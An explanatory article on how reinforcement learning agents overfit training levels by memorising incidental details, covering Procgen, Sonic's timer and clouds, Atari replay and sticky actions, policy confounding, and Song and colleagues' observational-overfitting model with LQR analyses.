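# How reinforcement learning agents memorise training levels through backgrounds, timers and other incidental details

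## Levels, seeds and the gap between training and unseen levels

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot arm, receives a number that rates how well it did, and adjusts itself to make higher numbers more likely. A well-known weakness is that an agent trained on a fixed set of game levels can master all of them and still fail on a new level of the same game, because it has learned to recognise the training levels by an incidental detail, such as a background or a timer, and to repeat what worked there. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that master ten levels and then often fail badly on the eleventh, though people make that step easily.

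### The training loop

Most algorithms share one cycle, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lays out. The agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, and then observes the next state along with a single number, the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting slightly less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

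where γ is a number just below 1. The policy is the part of the agent that maps observations to actions, and training aims to find a policy with a high average return.

The value function predicts the return still to come from a given state. In a game where a coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores, the reward one step away from the coin is still 0, but the value is close to 10. Many algorithms train a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. They compare how well an action turned out with the critic's prediction, and make actions that beat the prediction more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a standard algorithm of this type.

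In deep reinforcement learning both parts are neural networks, and the observation is often just the pixels on the screen. Reward is the agent's only guide to which pixels matter. According to the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a standard agent therefore exploits whatever correlates with reward, causal or not.

### Levels and seeds

A level is one fixed instance of an environment, with its own layout, its own graphics and sometimes its own physics. People design some levels by hand. Others come from a generator, a program that takes an integer, the seed, and builds a level from it. The same seed always yields the same level, so the seed serves as the level's identity. This is procedural generation, and it is how Procgen works, a suite of 16 arcade-style games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement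 Learning*. (Papers also use "seed" for the number that starts off the random choices in a training run. Here a seed always means a level.)

New seeds are easy to generate, so experimenters can keep most of them away from the agent. Procgen's recommended protocol is to train an agent on 200 levels at the easy setting, or 500 at the hard one, and then measure its score over the full range of levels. Levels the agent never saw in training, called held-out levels, come from the same generator, so they are new to the agent but pose the same kind of problem.

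The generalisation gap is the average return on training levels minus the average return on held-out levels. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\theta_i}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Theta}\left[R_\theta(\pi)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, θ₁ to θₙ are the seeds of the training levels, and R is the policy's average return on one level. The second term averages over every level the generator can produce, including the training levels. If the generator accepts 2³² seeds, a few hundred training levels have a negligible effect on this average.

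### Two rules with the same training score

Suppose a treasure lies at the left or right end of a corridor. The corridor wall is blue or red, and a small map on the screen shows which end the treasure is at. The agent trains on two levels, one with a blue wall and the treasure on the left, the other with a red wall and the treasure on the right. Across all the levels the generator can build, the wall's colour and the treasure's side are independent.

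| Wall | Treasure and map | In training? | "Follow the colour" | "Follow the map" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | left | yes | succeeds | succeeds |
| red | right | yes | succeeds | succeeds |
| blue | right | no | fails | succeeds |
| red | left | no | fails | succeeds |

Both rules score 100% in training. Over the full range of levels, the colour rule scores 50% and the map rule 100%, so their gaps are 50 points and zero. The two rules produce the same actions on the training levels, so they earn the same reward and training cannot favour either one on that basis, however long it lasts. Which rule the network learns presumably depends on which is easier to pick up, and a wall that fills half the screen may well be easier to learn from than a tiny map.

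One more training level, with a blue wall and the treasure on the right, would break the tie by reducing the colour rule to two successes in three. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar idea, "distinguishing levels", for levels on which the intended goal and a stand-in for it require different behaviour. The paper's training method cannot help if no such level is available before deployment.

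The accident in the example is common. With n training levels, the chance that wall colour lines up perfectly with the treasure's side, one way round or the other, is 2 × (½)ⁿ. That is one in two for two levels and about one in 500 for ten. But a screen image holds many details. If a thousand of them varied independently, each with even odds, about two would match the treasure's side across all ten levels by chance. Across twenty levels, probably none would. A network can also combine details, which creates many more possible matches, so real agents need far more levels than this calculation suggests.

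### What the gap leaves out

A bad agent can still have a small gap. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. Some of the small gaps in Procgen arose because the agents were poor on both sets of levels. It helps to know the random floor, which is the return of an agent that acts uniformly at random on the same levels. The gap also depends on how often the misleading pattern fails in the held-out levels. If colour matched side in 90% of them, an agent following the same bad colour rule would have a gap of only 10 points.

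Return can be a misleading measure. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) found cases in a platform game where the agent still ran forward after the visuals changed but no longer finished the level. They recommend reporting distance, progress and success alongside the return.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train some language models on a benchmark's training questions and others directly on its test questions. The two groups scored almost the same. The paper concludes that a split into seen and unseen items may no longer be a demanding enough test for such models.

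### Observational overfitting

The colour rule is an example of what Song and colleagues call observational overfitting, in which an agent overfits because of properties of the observation that are irrelevant to the underlying task. They also provide a formal model of observations for studying it under controlled conditions. In the example, the map is a semantic feature because it determines the right action on every level. Wall colour is a level-specific feature that identifies the two training levels but is useless on any others.

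Other kinds of overfitting also produce a gap. An agent can adapt too closely to the physics of its training levels, or learn a fixed series of actions and ignore the screen. To isolate the visual part of the gap, Cherepanov and colleagues kept the rules, physics and rewards of their game constant and changed only its appearance, in 34 pairs of training and test conditions. Any drop in performance must then come from how the policy responds to the picture. With a standard PPO agent, new backgrounds and altered colours or lighting often made the success rate collapse, while a new look for the agent's own character did little harm.

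In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) offer a method for telling apart the different ways an image-based policy can fail. They treat the agent as a recognition part, which reduces the image to a short list of features, followed by a decision part, which picks an action from that list.

A feature is irrelevant if it has no bearing on the right action. For example, the recognition part of a self-driving car might encode the make and model of every other car. This encoding contains all the information the decision part needs, but an unfamiliar model changes it, and the decision part may respond as if the traffic itself had changed.

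A spurious feature is one that correlated with success in training without causing it. For example, a robot might learn to turn at background landmarks and never learn to detect the obstacles, but those landmarks will be missing on a new course. Sometimes the agent's own routine creates the correlation, which *Breaking Habits* (2025) calls policy confounding. A robot that always takes the same route passes the same poster before the same turn, so the poster predicts the turn. A detail such as wall colour can be both irrelevant and spurious.

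An agent can also recognise its situation correctly but still choose badly. When Hüyük and colleagues forced agents to take random actions some of the time, the part of the agent that recognises situations still learned useful features, and nearly all of the loss in performance came from poor decisions.

They freeze the recognition part and retrain only the decision part on the test levels. Any performance this recovers had been lost because of the decision part, and the remaining loss comes from the recognition part, since no decision part can use information that the features lack.

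They tried this on small mazes in which the agent must fetch a key and open a locked door at the north end, centre or south end of a wall. In training, the colour of the key and door showed the door's position: red for north, green for centre and blue for south. In the test mazes, both were always grey. Regret in the table is how far the agent's score falls short of the best achievable score, with a maximum of 1.

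| What the agent saw | Regret in training | Regret in test mazes | Recognition share | Decision share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the normal image | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| false doors hiding the real one | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| key and door always grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

All three agents looked competent in training. The agent with the normal image could see where the door was but still failed, mostly because of its decisions. The agent with the false doors could identify the real door only by colour, and its performance fell mostly because it failed to recognise the door. This split between decisions and recognition is less certain than the totals, because the spread around the normal-image agent's two shares is wide (0.39 and 0.37). The normal-image and false-door agents had also never seen a grey door, so unfamiliarity may account for some of the failure.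 Swapping red and blue would have been a clearer test of whether the agent used colour to find the door.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and has learned that three objects on the line mean level 1, where the triangle is the part to reject. They derive an upper limit on the generalisation gap that rises with the amount of information the actor's features carry about which training level is on screen. If the features carry none, the gap is zero. But even an agent that inspects perfectly often can't avoid carrying some of this information. Some levels contain more defective parts than others, so even features that record only "accept" or "reject" carry some information about the level.

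Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure from memorisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that still avoid the obstacles on new levels but run past the coin that earns the reward and on to the wrong place. An agent that has only memorised its training levels lacks these general skills and tends to die or get stuck on a new level.

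### Testing on the training levels

The standard benchmarks long hid this gap. On Atari games and MuJoCo, a simulator for robot bodies, researchers evaluated an agent in exactly the environment where it had trained, as Kirk and colleagues note, so the gap was zero by definition. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the work by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, likened this to testing on the training set, a well-known mistake in ordinary machine learning. Techniques that discourage memorisation, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, were rare in deep reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues suggest this was because the techniques showed no benefit when agents were tested where they had trained.

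Atari games were an extreme case. They were deterministic, so the same button presses from the same start always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reports that agents could match the best published scores by memorising one effective sequence of actions and ignoring what was on the screen. Its remedy, sticky actions, makes the game repeat the previous action at random moments, so a memorised sequence no longer matches the state of the game. Sticky actions would not stop an agent from using the colour rule, because that rule depends on what is on the screen.

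In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues deliberately reproduced the older practice of training agents on a fixed sequence of levels, with each episode ending at the first failure. In most of the games, the agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth, and their training curves gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". When the researchers then tested the same agents on randomly chosen level sequences, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games' levels in general.

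## Sonic the Hedgehog: reading the timer and the clouds

In the Sonic the Hedgehog games, the player runs and jumps, mostly to the right, through levels full of pits, enemies and springs. Song and colleagues opened their study of observational overfitting with Sonic because an agent could learn its training levels while seeing only the scoreboard in the corner of the screen.

### The benchmark

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) splits 58 levels from three Sonic games into 47 for training and 11 for testing. The benchmark uses Gym Retro, OpenAI's toolkit for turning old console games into training environments. Each Sonic game consists of zones with their own textures and objects, and each zone consists of acts that share this scenery but differ in layout. The test levels are single acts from zones that also appear in training. For example, an agent trains on Acts 1 and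 3 of Green Hill Zone and is tested on Act 2.

Reward is proportional to horizontal distance from the start. Reaching the end of a level earns 9,000 points, whatever its length, plus up to 1,000 for speed. An episode ends when Sonic finishes the level, loses a life or runs out of time after about five minutes. Human players who practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for an hour averaged 7,438 points on the test levels.

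Song and colleagues trained one policy on all 47 levels until it averaged 5,000 points. They then measured its average return on the 11 unseen levels, from several starting positions and without further training. An average of 5,000 is far from mastery of every level. The PPO agent that Nichol and colleagues trained on the same 47 levels had a similar final average, 5,084, but its scores ranged from 1,088 to 9,918 across levels.

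### What a saliency map can show

Song and colleagues first looked for the overfitting with saliency maps. A saliency map is an overlay on the game screen that marks where a change to the image would most change the network's output. They used a method from Greydanus (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. It takes one frame, blurs a small patch of it, feeds the blurred frame to the network and measures how far the output moves. Repeating this across the screen gives every patch a score:

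$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I'_{ij}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here I is the original frame, I′ᵢⱼ is the frame with a blur around pixel (i, j), and π(·) is the network's list of scores for the possible actions. The same calculation works for the critic, with the predicted return in place of the action scores.

In Sonic, the maps highlighted the timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and textures in the background. None of these can help or hurt Sonic, which suggests that the agent was relying on incidental details.

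The maps are weaker evidence than they look, though. A bright patch shows that the output is sensitive to that part of the screen, but it doesn't show what the network uses that part for or whether using it does any harm. Blurring also creates an image unlike those the network was trained on, and some of the change in output may come from that unfamiliarity. A dark patch is ambiguous too, because if the timer and the clouds both track progress, blurring one leaves the other in place and the output may hardly change. The maps may also describe the critic, which predicts future reward, rather than the actor, which chooses the button presses. Greydanus coloured the critic's sensitivity red and the actor's blue, and the Sonic highlights are red. If Song and colleagues kept that convention, the highlights show what the reward prediction depends on, which need not be what the button presses depend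 on.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps on reinforcement learning agents and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing these by changing something in the game and watching what the agent does.

### Two experiments with the scoreboard

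Song and colleagues ran two experiments of roughly this kind. In one, they trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000 points on the training levels, about as many as Nichol and colleagues' agent scored with the whole screen. A scoreboard shows no pits or enemies, so the agent must have memorised what to press. This is a memorisation test, an experiment that removes everything that could generalise so that any success in training has to come from memory.

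It is less clear what the agent read from the scoreboard. Song and colleagues wrote in a workshop version of the paper that the timer alone was enough, but in the fuller version they mention the scoreboard. The difference matters because the timer starts from zero on every level, so an agent that saw only the timer would have to behave the same way at the same moment on all 47 levels. It seems very unlikely that one routine could average 5,000 across so many layouts. Sonic's scoreboard also shows the score and the number of rings collected, which soon differ from level to level, and some scenery may have been visible behind the digits. The agent could have used either to identify the level, but Song and colleagues do not explain how it told the levels apart.

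The experiment also doesn't show whether an agent relies on the scoreboard when it can see the rest of the screen. Song and colleagues tested this in the other experiment by covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, and comparing scores on the unseen levels. They used two image-processing networks, NatureCNN and the deeper IMPALA.

| Network | Test reward, scoreboard visible | Test reward, scoreboard covered | Gain |
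|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 89 |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 120 |

The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains are about two and three times that size. Covering the scoreboard made the agents better at new levels, as one would expect if they had been using it to memorise the training levels. A black rectangle of the same size elsewhere on the screen would have been a useful control, since covering any part of the screen might discourage memorisation a little.

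The gains are tiny beside the generalisation gap. With training reward at 5,000, covering the scoreboard shrank the gap from about 3,950 to 3,860 points for NatureCNN and from 3,870 to 3,750 for IMPALA. Roughly 97% of it remained. (This is a rough figure. An agent that starts partway through a test level has less distance left to earn points on, so training and test scores are not strictly comparable.)

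The clouds and textures were still on the screen and probably account for some of the rest. But 47 levels may be too few to teach an agent to play Sonic in general. Cobbe and colleagues attribute agents' struggles on this benchmark to the small number of training levels. Nichol and colleagues found that their agent's score on unseen levels, without practice there, barely rose after the first few million timesteps of a training run that lasted hundreds of millions. Nearly all the later improvement was on the training levels.

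### Why a clock is enough

A Sonic level always starts from the same state, s₀. If the game is deterministic, the next state depends only on the current state and the buttons the agent presses:

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

If the agent chooses its buttons from the clock alone, by some rule aₜ = μ(t), then s₁ = T(s₀, μ(0)), s₂ = T(s₁, μ(1)), and so on. The time therefore determines every later state. If Sonic reaches the edge of a pit after 12 seconds on one attempt, he does so on every attempt, and the right move at 12 seconds is always to jump. A table of which buttons to press at each time is enough for the agent to complete this level.

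Training can fill in such a table of times and actions from the beginning of the level onwards. Sonic falls into the pit many times, until on one attempt the agent happens to jump at 12 seconds and earns more reward than usual. PPO then makes a jump at 12 seconds more likely. Once the jump is reliable, Sonic also reaches the next obstacle at a fixed time, and the process repeats. On an unseen level the pits are in other places, so the table is useless.

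The Sonic benchmark isn't quite deterministic, however. Nichol and colleagues added a little randomness to the controls because they knew that agents could exploit determinism. The agent chooses buttons about 15 times a second, and each choice has a 25% chance of taking effect one frame (a sixtieth of a second) late. If Song and colleagues kept this rule, the elapsed time determined Sonic's position only approximately.

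Nichol and colleagues tested a simple script called JERK, which never looks at the screen. It runs right with occasional jumps, backs up when it gets stuck, and replays its most successful action sequences more and more often. Over a million timesteps on each test level, JERK averaged 1,904 points per episode, against 1,489 for a PPO agent that could see the screen and had the same amount of practice. The learning algorithm Rainbow beat both with 2,749. Blind replay therefore worked well enough, despite the random delays, to outscore a standard agent, though Nichol and colleagues attribute part of JERK's performance to its exploration strategy, which they had tailored to the game.

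The clouds can be a better guide to Sonic's position than the timer. Song and colleagues point out that the background of a side-scrolling game moves backwards as the character moves forwards. An agent that follows the clouds can therefore track how far Sonic has travelled, even if a late jump has put him behind schedule. A memorising agent also needs to know which zone it is in, and it can identify the zone from the textures. A test act has the same textures but different ground, so the agent may well respond with moves that suited another act.

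### Replaying Atari games blind

The Atari agents that memorised one sequence of actions didn't need a clock. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* examines the Brute, an algorithm built to play this way. It keeps a tree of every history of actions and screens it has encountered, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. In a deterministic game, a single visit is enough to learn exactly what an action does. In an earlier comparison, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

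With sticky actions, the remedy for such replay, a single number ς sets how often the previous action replaces the new one:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

At the recommended setting, ς = 0.25, the chance that twenty choices in a row take effect on time is about 0.3%. The table compares the Brute with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), an agent that learns to predict from the screen how much return each action will bring.

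| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scores twice as high as DQN at Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions. Adding them makes its score collapse, while DQN loses at most 11%. An older remedy, starting each game with a random number of idle steps, works less well because the game is still deterministic after that, so methods like the Brute can cope.

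Sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, would hurt a Sonic agent that relied on the clock, because it could not tell that it was behind schedule. They would do much less harm to an agent that relied on the clouds. Sticky actions have also failed to prevent memorisation in mazes. Agents that have mastered an Atari game can fail after small changes to it.

### Policy confounding

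The clock predicts Sonic's position only because the agent runs the level the same way each time. If it sometimes turned back or took another route, Sonic could be almost anywhere at 12 seconds. This is policy confounding, as with the robot and the poster. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trace it to the way an agent's behaviour narrows during training. An agent tries many actions early on, but once its policy settles, it repeats the same few sequences of states. Within those sequences, a detail such as the time reliably predicts something that matters, so the network can ignore the thing itself.

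Their definition compares what a detail predicts under the agent's own policy with what it predicts in general. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the network keeps, for example the clock reading. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some states and some action, at least one of these holds:

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s_t), a_t) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)), a_t)$$

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\Phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \Phi(s_t), a_t) \neq \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\Phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)), a_t)$$

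The first line is about the reward, and the second is about what the agent will observe next. The left side of each covers only the states that the policy visits. On the right, "do" is an operator from causal inference that sets Φ to a given value and considers every state with that value, including states the policy never reaches. If the two sides differ, Φ predicts well only as long as the agent follows the same policy.

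Suau and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a small grid called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then must travel right and reach the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the other goal and −0.1 for each step. The signal disappears after the first cell, but the agent can still refer to it later because its input includes recent observations.

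The best policy immediately goes up after a green signal or down after a purple one, then heads straight for the goal. From the second step onwards, the agent no longer needs the signal, because if it is on the upper path, the signal must have been green. In terms of the definition, standing on the green goal is worth +1 under this policy, but across all the ways of getting there it could be worth +1 or −1.

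To test whether agents stop using the signal, Suau and colleagues trained them in the normal maze and evaluated them in one with a patch of ice in the middle. The ice makes an agent slip from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. An agent that still used the signal could cross back and finish at the correct goal.

The PPO agents' scores on the icy maze first rose along with their training scores, then fell once the agents had committed to their preferred paths. To check the cause, Suau and colleagues switched the remembered signal from green to purple, left the other inputs alone, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the signal strongly influenced the agents' actions near the goals. By 100,000 steps it mattered only in the first cell, so the agents had learned the rule that works everywhere and then lost it. This test is better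 evidence than a saliency map made by blurring, because the experimenters changed one meaningful input to another value that the agents knew.

DQN agents did not have this problem at first. DQN learns from a store of past experience, which includes episodes from its earlier, more varied policies. An agent that could store 100,000 experiences kept performing well on the icy maze long after its policy had settled. When the limit was only 10,000, recent repetitive episodes filled the store and performance on the ice declined. Making the agent take a random action 10% of the time fixed this. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones had a similar effect.

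Random actions did not fix the problem in Key2Door, another of the grids, where the agent collects a key at the start of a corridor and opens a door at the far end. The agent can't see whether it is holding the key, and it learns to treat being near the door as proof that it is. Random actions may have failed because an agent that always starts beside the key will nearly always have it by the time it reaches the door. Suau and colleagues designed these grids to show the effect, and they leave open how common it is in larger tasks.

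They also describe a grid modelled on the Sonic result, in which the agent can see its location and how many steps it has taken. The step count alone is enough to choose every action when the agent follows a fixed route, but when it moves randomly, only its location predicts the reward.

This dependence on behaviour distinguishes policy confounding from correlations built into the environment. In the corridor example, a blue wall went with treasure on the left in training no matter how the agent moved, even at random. If the agent acted at random in the other two examples, the link between the clock and Sonic's position would disappear, and so would the link between the upper path and the green signal.

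Suau and colleagues count both the timer and the clouds in Sonic as examples of policy confounding. The timer fits well, but the clouds seem to fit only partly. The game ties the background to Sonic's horizontal position, however he got there, and only the rest of the situation, such as his height or the positions of enemies, depends on the agent's habits. More varied play on the same 47 levels could therefore make the timer an unreliable guide. It would affect the clouds much less, because the same clouds would still appear at the same pits until the agent met levels with pits in other places.

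## One task under changing observations: a controlled test

An agent may do badly on Sonic's unseen acts because it relied on the clouds or because it trained on too few layouts, and we can't tell which from its test score. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by building artificial tasks in which only the observation changes between levels, while the physics, rewards and goal stay the same. An agent that ignored the misleading part of the observation would score the same on training and held-out levels, so a gap between the two scores suggests observational overfitting.

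### The model

Each level has a hidden state s, such as the angles and speeds of a simulated robot's joints. The agent sees only an observation made from it:

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s), g_\theta(s))$$

The function f produces the semantic features and is the same on every level. The function g_θ produces the level-specific features and varies with the level's seed θ. The function h combines the two outputs into one observation. In Sonic, f would draw Sonic, the enemies and the items, g_θ would draw the scenery, and h would compose the picture. In the experiments, f and g_θ are random matrices or random image-generating networks, and h puts their outputs side by side.

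The background g_θ(s) changes whenever the state changes, so on any one level the agent can get all the information it needs from the background alone. Each observation therefore contains this information twice, in one form that is the same on every level and another that is different on each. An agent can do well in training by learning to use either form, but only the first helps on a held-out level.

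Other researchers had already tested agents against changing backgrounds that carried no information about the state. Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the black background of Atari games with clips of driving cars, picked at random from 840 videos. The cars move regardless of what happens in the game, so they can distract the agent but can't help it choose an action. In some games the agents lost only a little of their score, and in others they failed completely. Flickering random noise usually lowered scores less than the videos did.

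An agent that fails with a video of cars in the background fails in training too, because it never learns to pick out the game. With Song and colleagues' backgrounds, an agent may train well and fail only on held-out levels. The two kinds of background overlap somewhat. If the same video started at the same frame in every episode of a deterministic game, it would work as a clock, much like Sonic's timer.

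### Many policies fit one level

The simplest version of the test uses the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control theory. The state is a list of numbers, and the agent tries to keep them all near zero without using large actions:

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t, \qquad \text{cost} = \sum_t \left( s_t^\top Q s_t + a_t^\top R a_t \right)$$

The matrices A and B describe the physics, and Q and R set the penalties for large states and large actions. A lower cost means a higher reward. The best policy is linear, multiplying the state by a fixed matrix P. Song and colleagues chose this problem because they could calculate the cost and its gradient exactly, so bad luck in exploration or noise in the training signal can't explain the results.

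The agent observes W_c s and W_θ s, where W_c is the same matrix on every level and W_θ is a new random one for each level. Both satisfy WᵀW = I, which means that they scramble the state without losing any of it. A linear policy has a weight matrix for each part of the observation:

$$a = K_1 W_c s + K_2 W_\theta s$$

On one training level, this policy is perfect whenever K₁W_c + K₂W_θ = P. Many pairs of matrices satisfy the equation. For any number α, one can choose

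$$K_1 = \alpha P W_c^\top, \qquad K_2 = (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top$$

and the sum is αP + (1 − α)P = P. With α = 1 the agent uses only the semantic features, with α = 0 it uses only the background, and every value in between scores just as well.

On a new level θ′, the same policy multiplies the state by

$$\alpha P + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'}$$

If the background has many more dimensions than the state, the product W_θᵀW_θ′ of two random scramblings is close to zero. An agent with α = ½ would then respond about half as strongly as it should, with a small random error. The only policy that is right on every level has K₂ = 0.

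### The one-dimensional case

One number for the state is enough to show which of these policies training finds. Let the agent observe s and ws, where w is +1 on some levels and −1 on others. It has two weights, so its action is (k₁ + wk₂)s, and the right action on every level is ps. Taking the average of s² to be 1, the training error and its gradient are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(k_1 + w k_2 - p)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_1} = k_1 + w k_2 - p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_2} = w\,(k_1 + w k_2 - p)$$

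Suppose that the agent trains only on a level with w = +1. The two derivatives are then equal, so every step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. If they both start at zero, they stay equal and end at p/2 each. With p = 1 and a step size of ¼, training goes as follows:

| Step | k₁ | k₂ | Response where w = +1 (k₁ + k₂) | Response where w = −1 (k₁ − k₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
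| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.875 | 0 |
| limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent becomes perfect on the training level but does nothing on the unseen level, because its two weights cancel there. Its response on the unseen level is k₁ − k₂, which training never changes. If the weights had started at random values, the agent would behave on the unseen level exactly as it did before training.

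Training on both levels requires k₁ + k₂ = p and k₁ − k₂ = p, so k₂ = 0 and k₁ = p. The second level leaves only one solution, like the extra level in the corridor example. With only one level, gradient descent splits the weight evenly between the reliable input and the unreliable one.

The even split depends on both inputs having the same size. If the background were three times as strong, so that the agent observed s and 3ws, an agent trained from zero would get 10% of its response from the reliable input and 90% from the background. On the unseen level it would push the wrong way at 80% of full strength. A prominent detail can therefore do more harm than a faint one, even if both are equally informative in training.

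### More levels, and the weights left over from the start

Song and colleagues also analysed the case of m training levels, using a simplified LQR in which the agent takes one action and should cancel the state exactly. They assume that the training levels' background matrices are orthogonal to one another, so what the agent learns from one background doesn't affect its response to another.

If all the weights start at zero, the semantic features end up with a share m/(m + 1) of the full response. One level gives one half, as in the one-dimensional case, and ten levels give ten elevenths. Random starting weights create a second problem. Gradient descent changes the policy only along directions that appear in the training observations, so the weights along all other directions keep their random starting values. A new level has a new background, and some of these untrained weights then affect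 the policy's output.

Their formula for the average cost on new levels has a term for each problem. With n numbers in the state, p in the background and starting weights of standard deviation ψ, it simplifies to

$$\frac{n}{2(m+1)^2}\left(1+\frac{nm}{p}\right) + \frac{(\psi n)^2}{2(m+1)}\left(2 + m - \frac{n m^2}{p}\right)$$

The table gives the results for n = 10, p = 1,000 and ψ = 1. The cost on the training levels is zero in every row, and an agent that does nothing has a cost of 5.

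| Training levels | Share of response from semantic features | Cost on new levels, weights starting at zero | Added cost from random starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 1.0 |

Most of the added cost comes from weights that training never changed. It falls sharply only at 100 levels, when the training backgrounds together cover all 1,000 dimensions. Starting weights of size 1 are large, and the added cost is proportional to ψ², so weights a tenth of the size would add a hundredth as much. Even these smaller weights would account for most of the cost after training on ten levels.

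*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) shows a related result for the full LQR problem. How well a trained policy performs from unseen starting states depends on how widely the system's own dynamics carry it through the possible states from the training starting states. In both results, generalisation depends on which directions are visited during training.

### The size of the background

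In the full LQR problem, which runs over many steps, Song and colleagues trained agents that by default observed 100 semantic numbers and 1,000 background numbers. When they varied the background from roughly 90 to 1,800 numbers, the gap grew approximately with the square root of the background's size, so a background four times as large roughly doubled the gap. They read this rate off a plot and didn't derive it.

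The one-step formula predicts no such growth, because a larger background spreads the same amount of information over more inputs without changing its total strength. Song and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that the difference comes from the shape of the cost function. The one-step cost is convex, like a single bowl, but the full cost isn't, and they think gradient descent on the full cost tends to reach solutions that generalise worse.

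### Depth, width and implicit regularisation

Regularisation is anything that steers training towards simpler solutions. Explicit regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective, such as one for large weights. Implicit regularisation comes from choices outside the objective, such as the structure of the network or the training algorithm.

An explicit penalty would make these tasks too easy. The background always arrives through the same inputs, so a penalty on the first layer's weights can train the network to ignore them. Song and colleagues confirmed that such penalties shrink the gap, but they concentrated on implicit regularisation, keeping the training settings fixed and changing only the network.

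In the LQR problem, they replaced the single matrix K with a product of several matrices:

$$K = K_0 K_1 \cdots K_j$$

A product of matrices is another matrix, so the extra layers don't let the policy do anything new. They still reduced the gap, and so did widening a two-layer policy. The combined matrix K was also smaller by three standard measures of size. Song and colleagues conclude that the extra layers bias gradient descent towards simpler policies.

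The starting weights may account for some of this. Each layer began as an orthogonal matrix scaled by 0.5, so two layers together started at a scale of about 0.25 and three at about 0.125. Deeper policies therefore had smaller starting weights overall, and in the one-step problem smaller starting weights mean a smaller gap. Starting every policy at the same overall scale would show whether this explains part of the effect. The scaling doesn't explain as easily why width helped.

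Song and colleagues next used the same kind of observation with neural networks and PPO. The tasks were CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and several simulated bodies from MuJoCo. Each task had ten training levels, and each observation contained 30 semantic numbers and 100 background numbers. Training on ten levels clearly raised the score on held-out levels in CartPole and in Swimmer, a snake-like body that moves through liquid, but not in other tasks. The effect of constructing observations this way therefore varies greatly with the task's physics.

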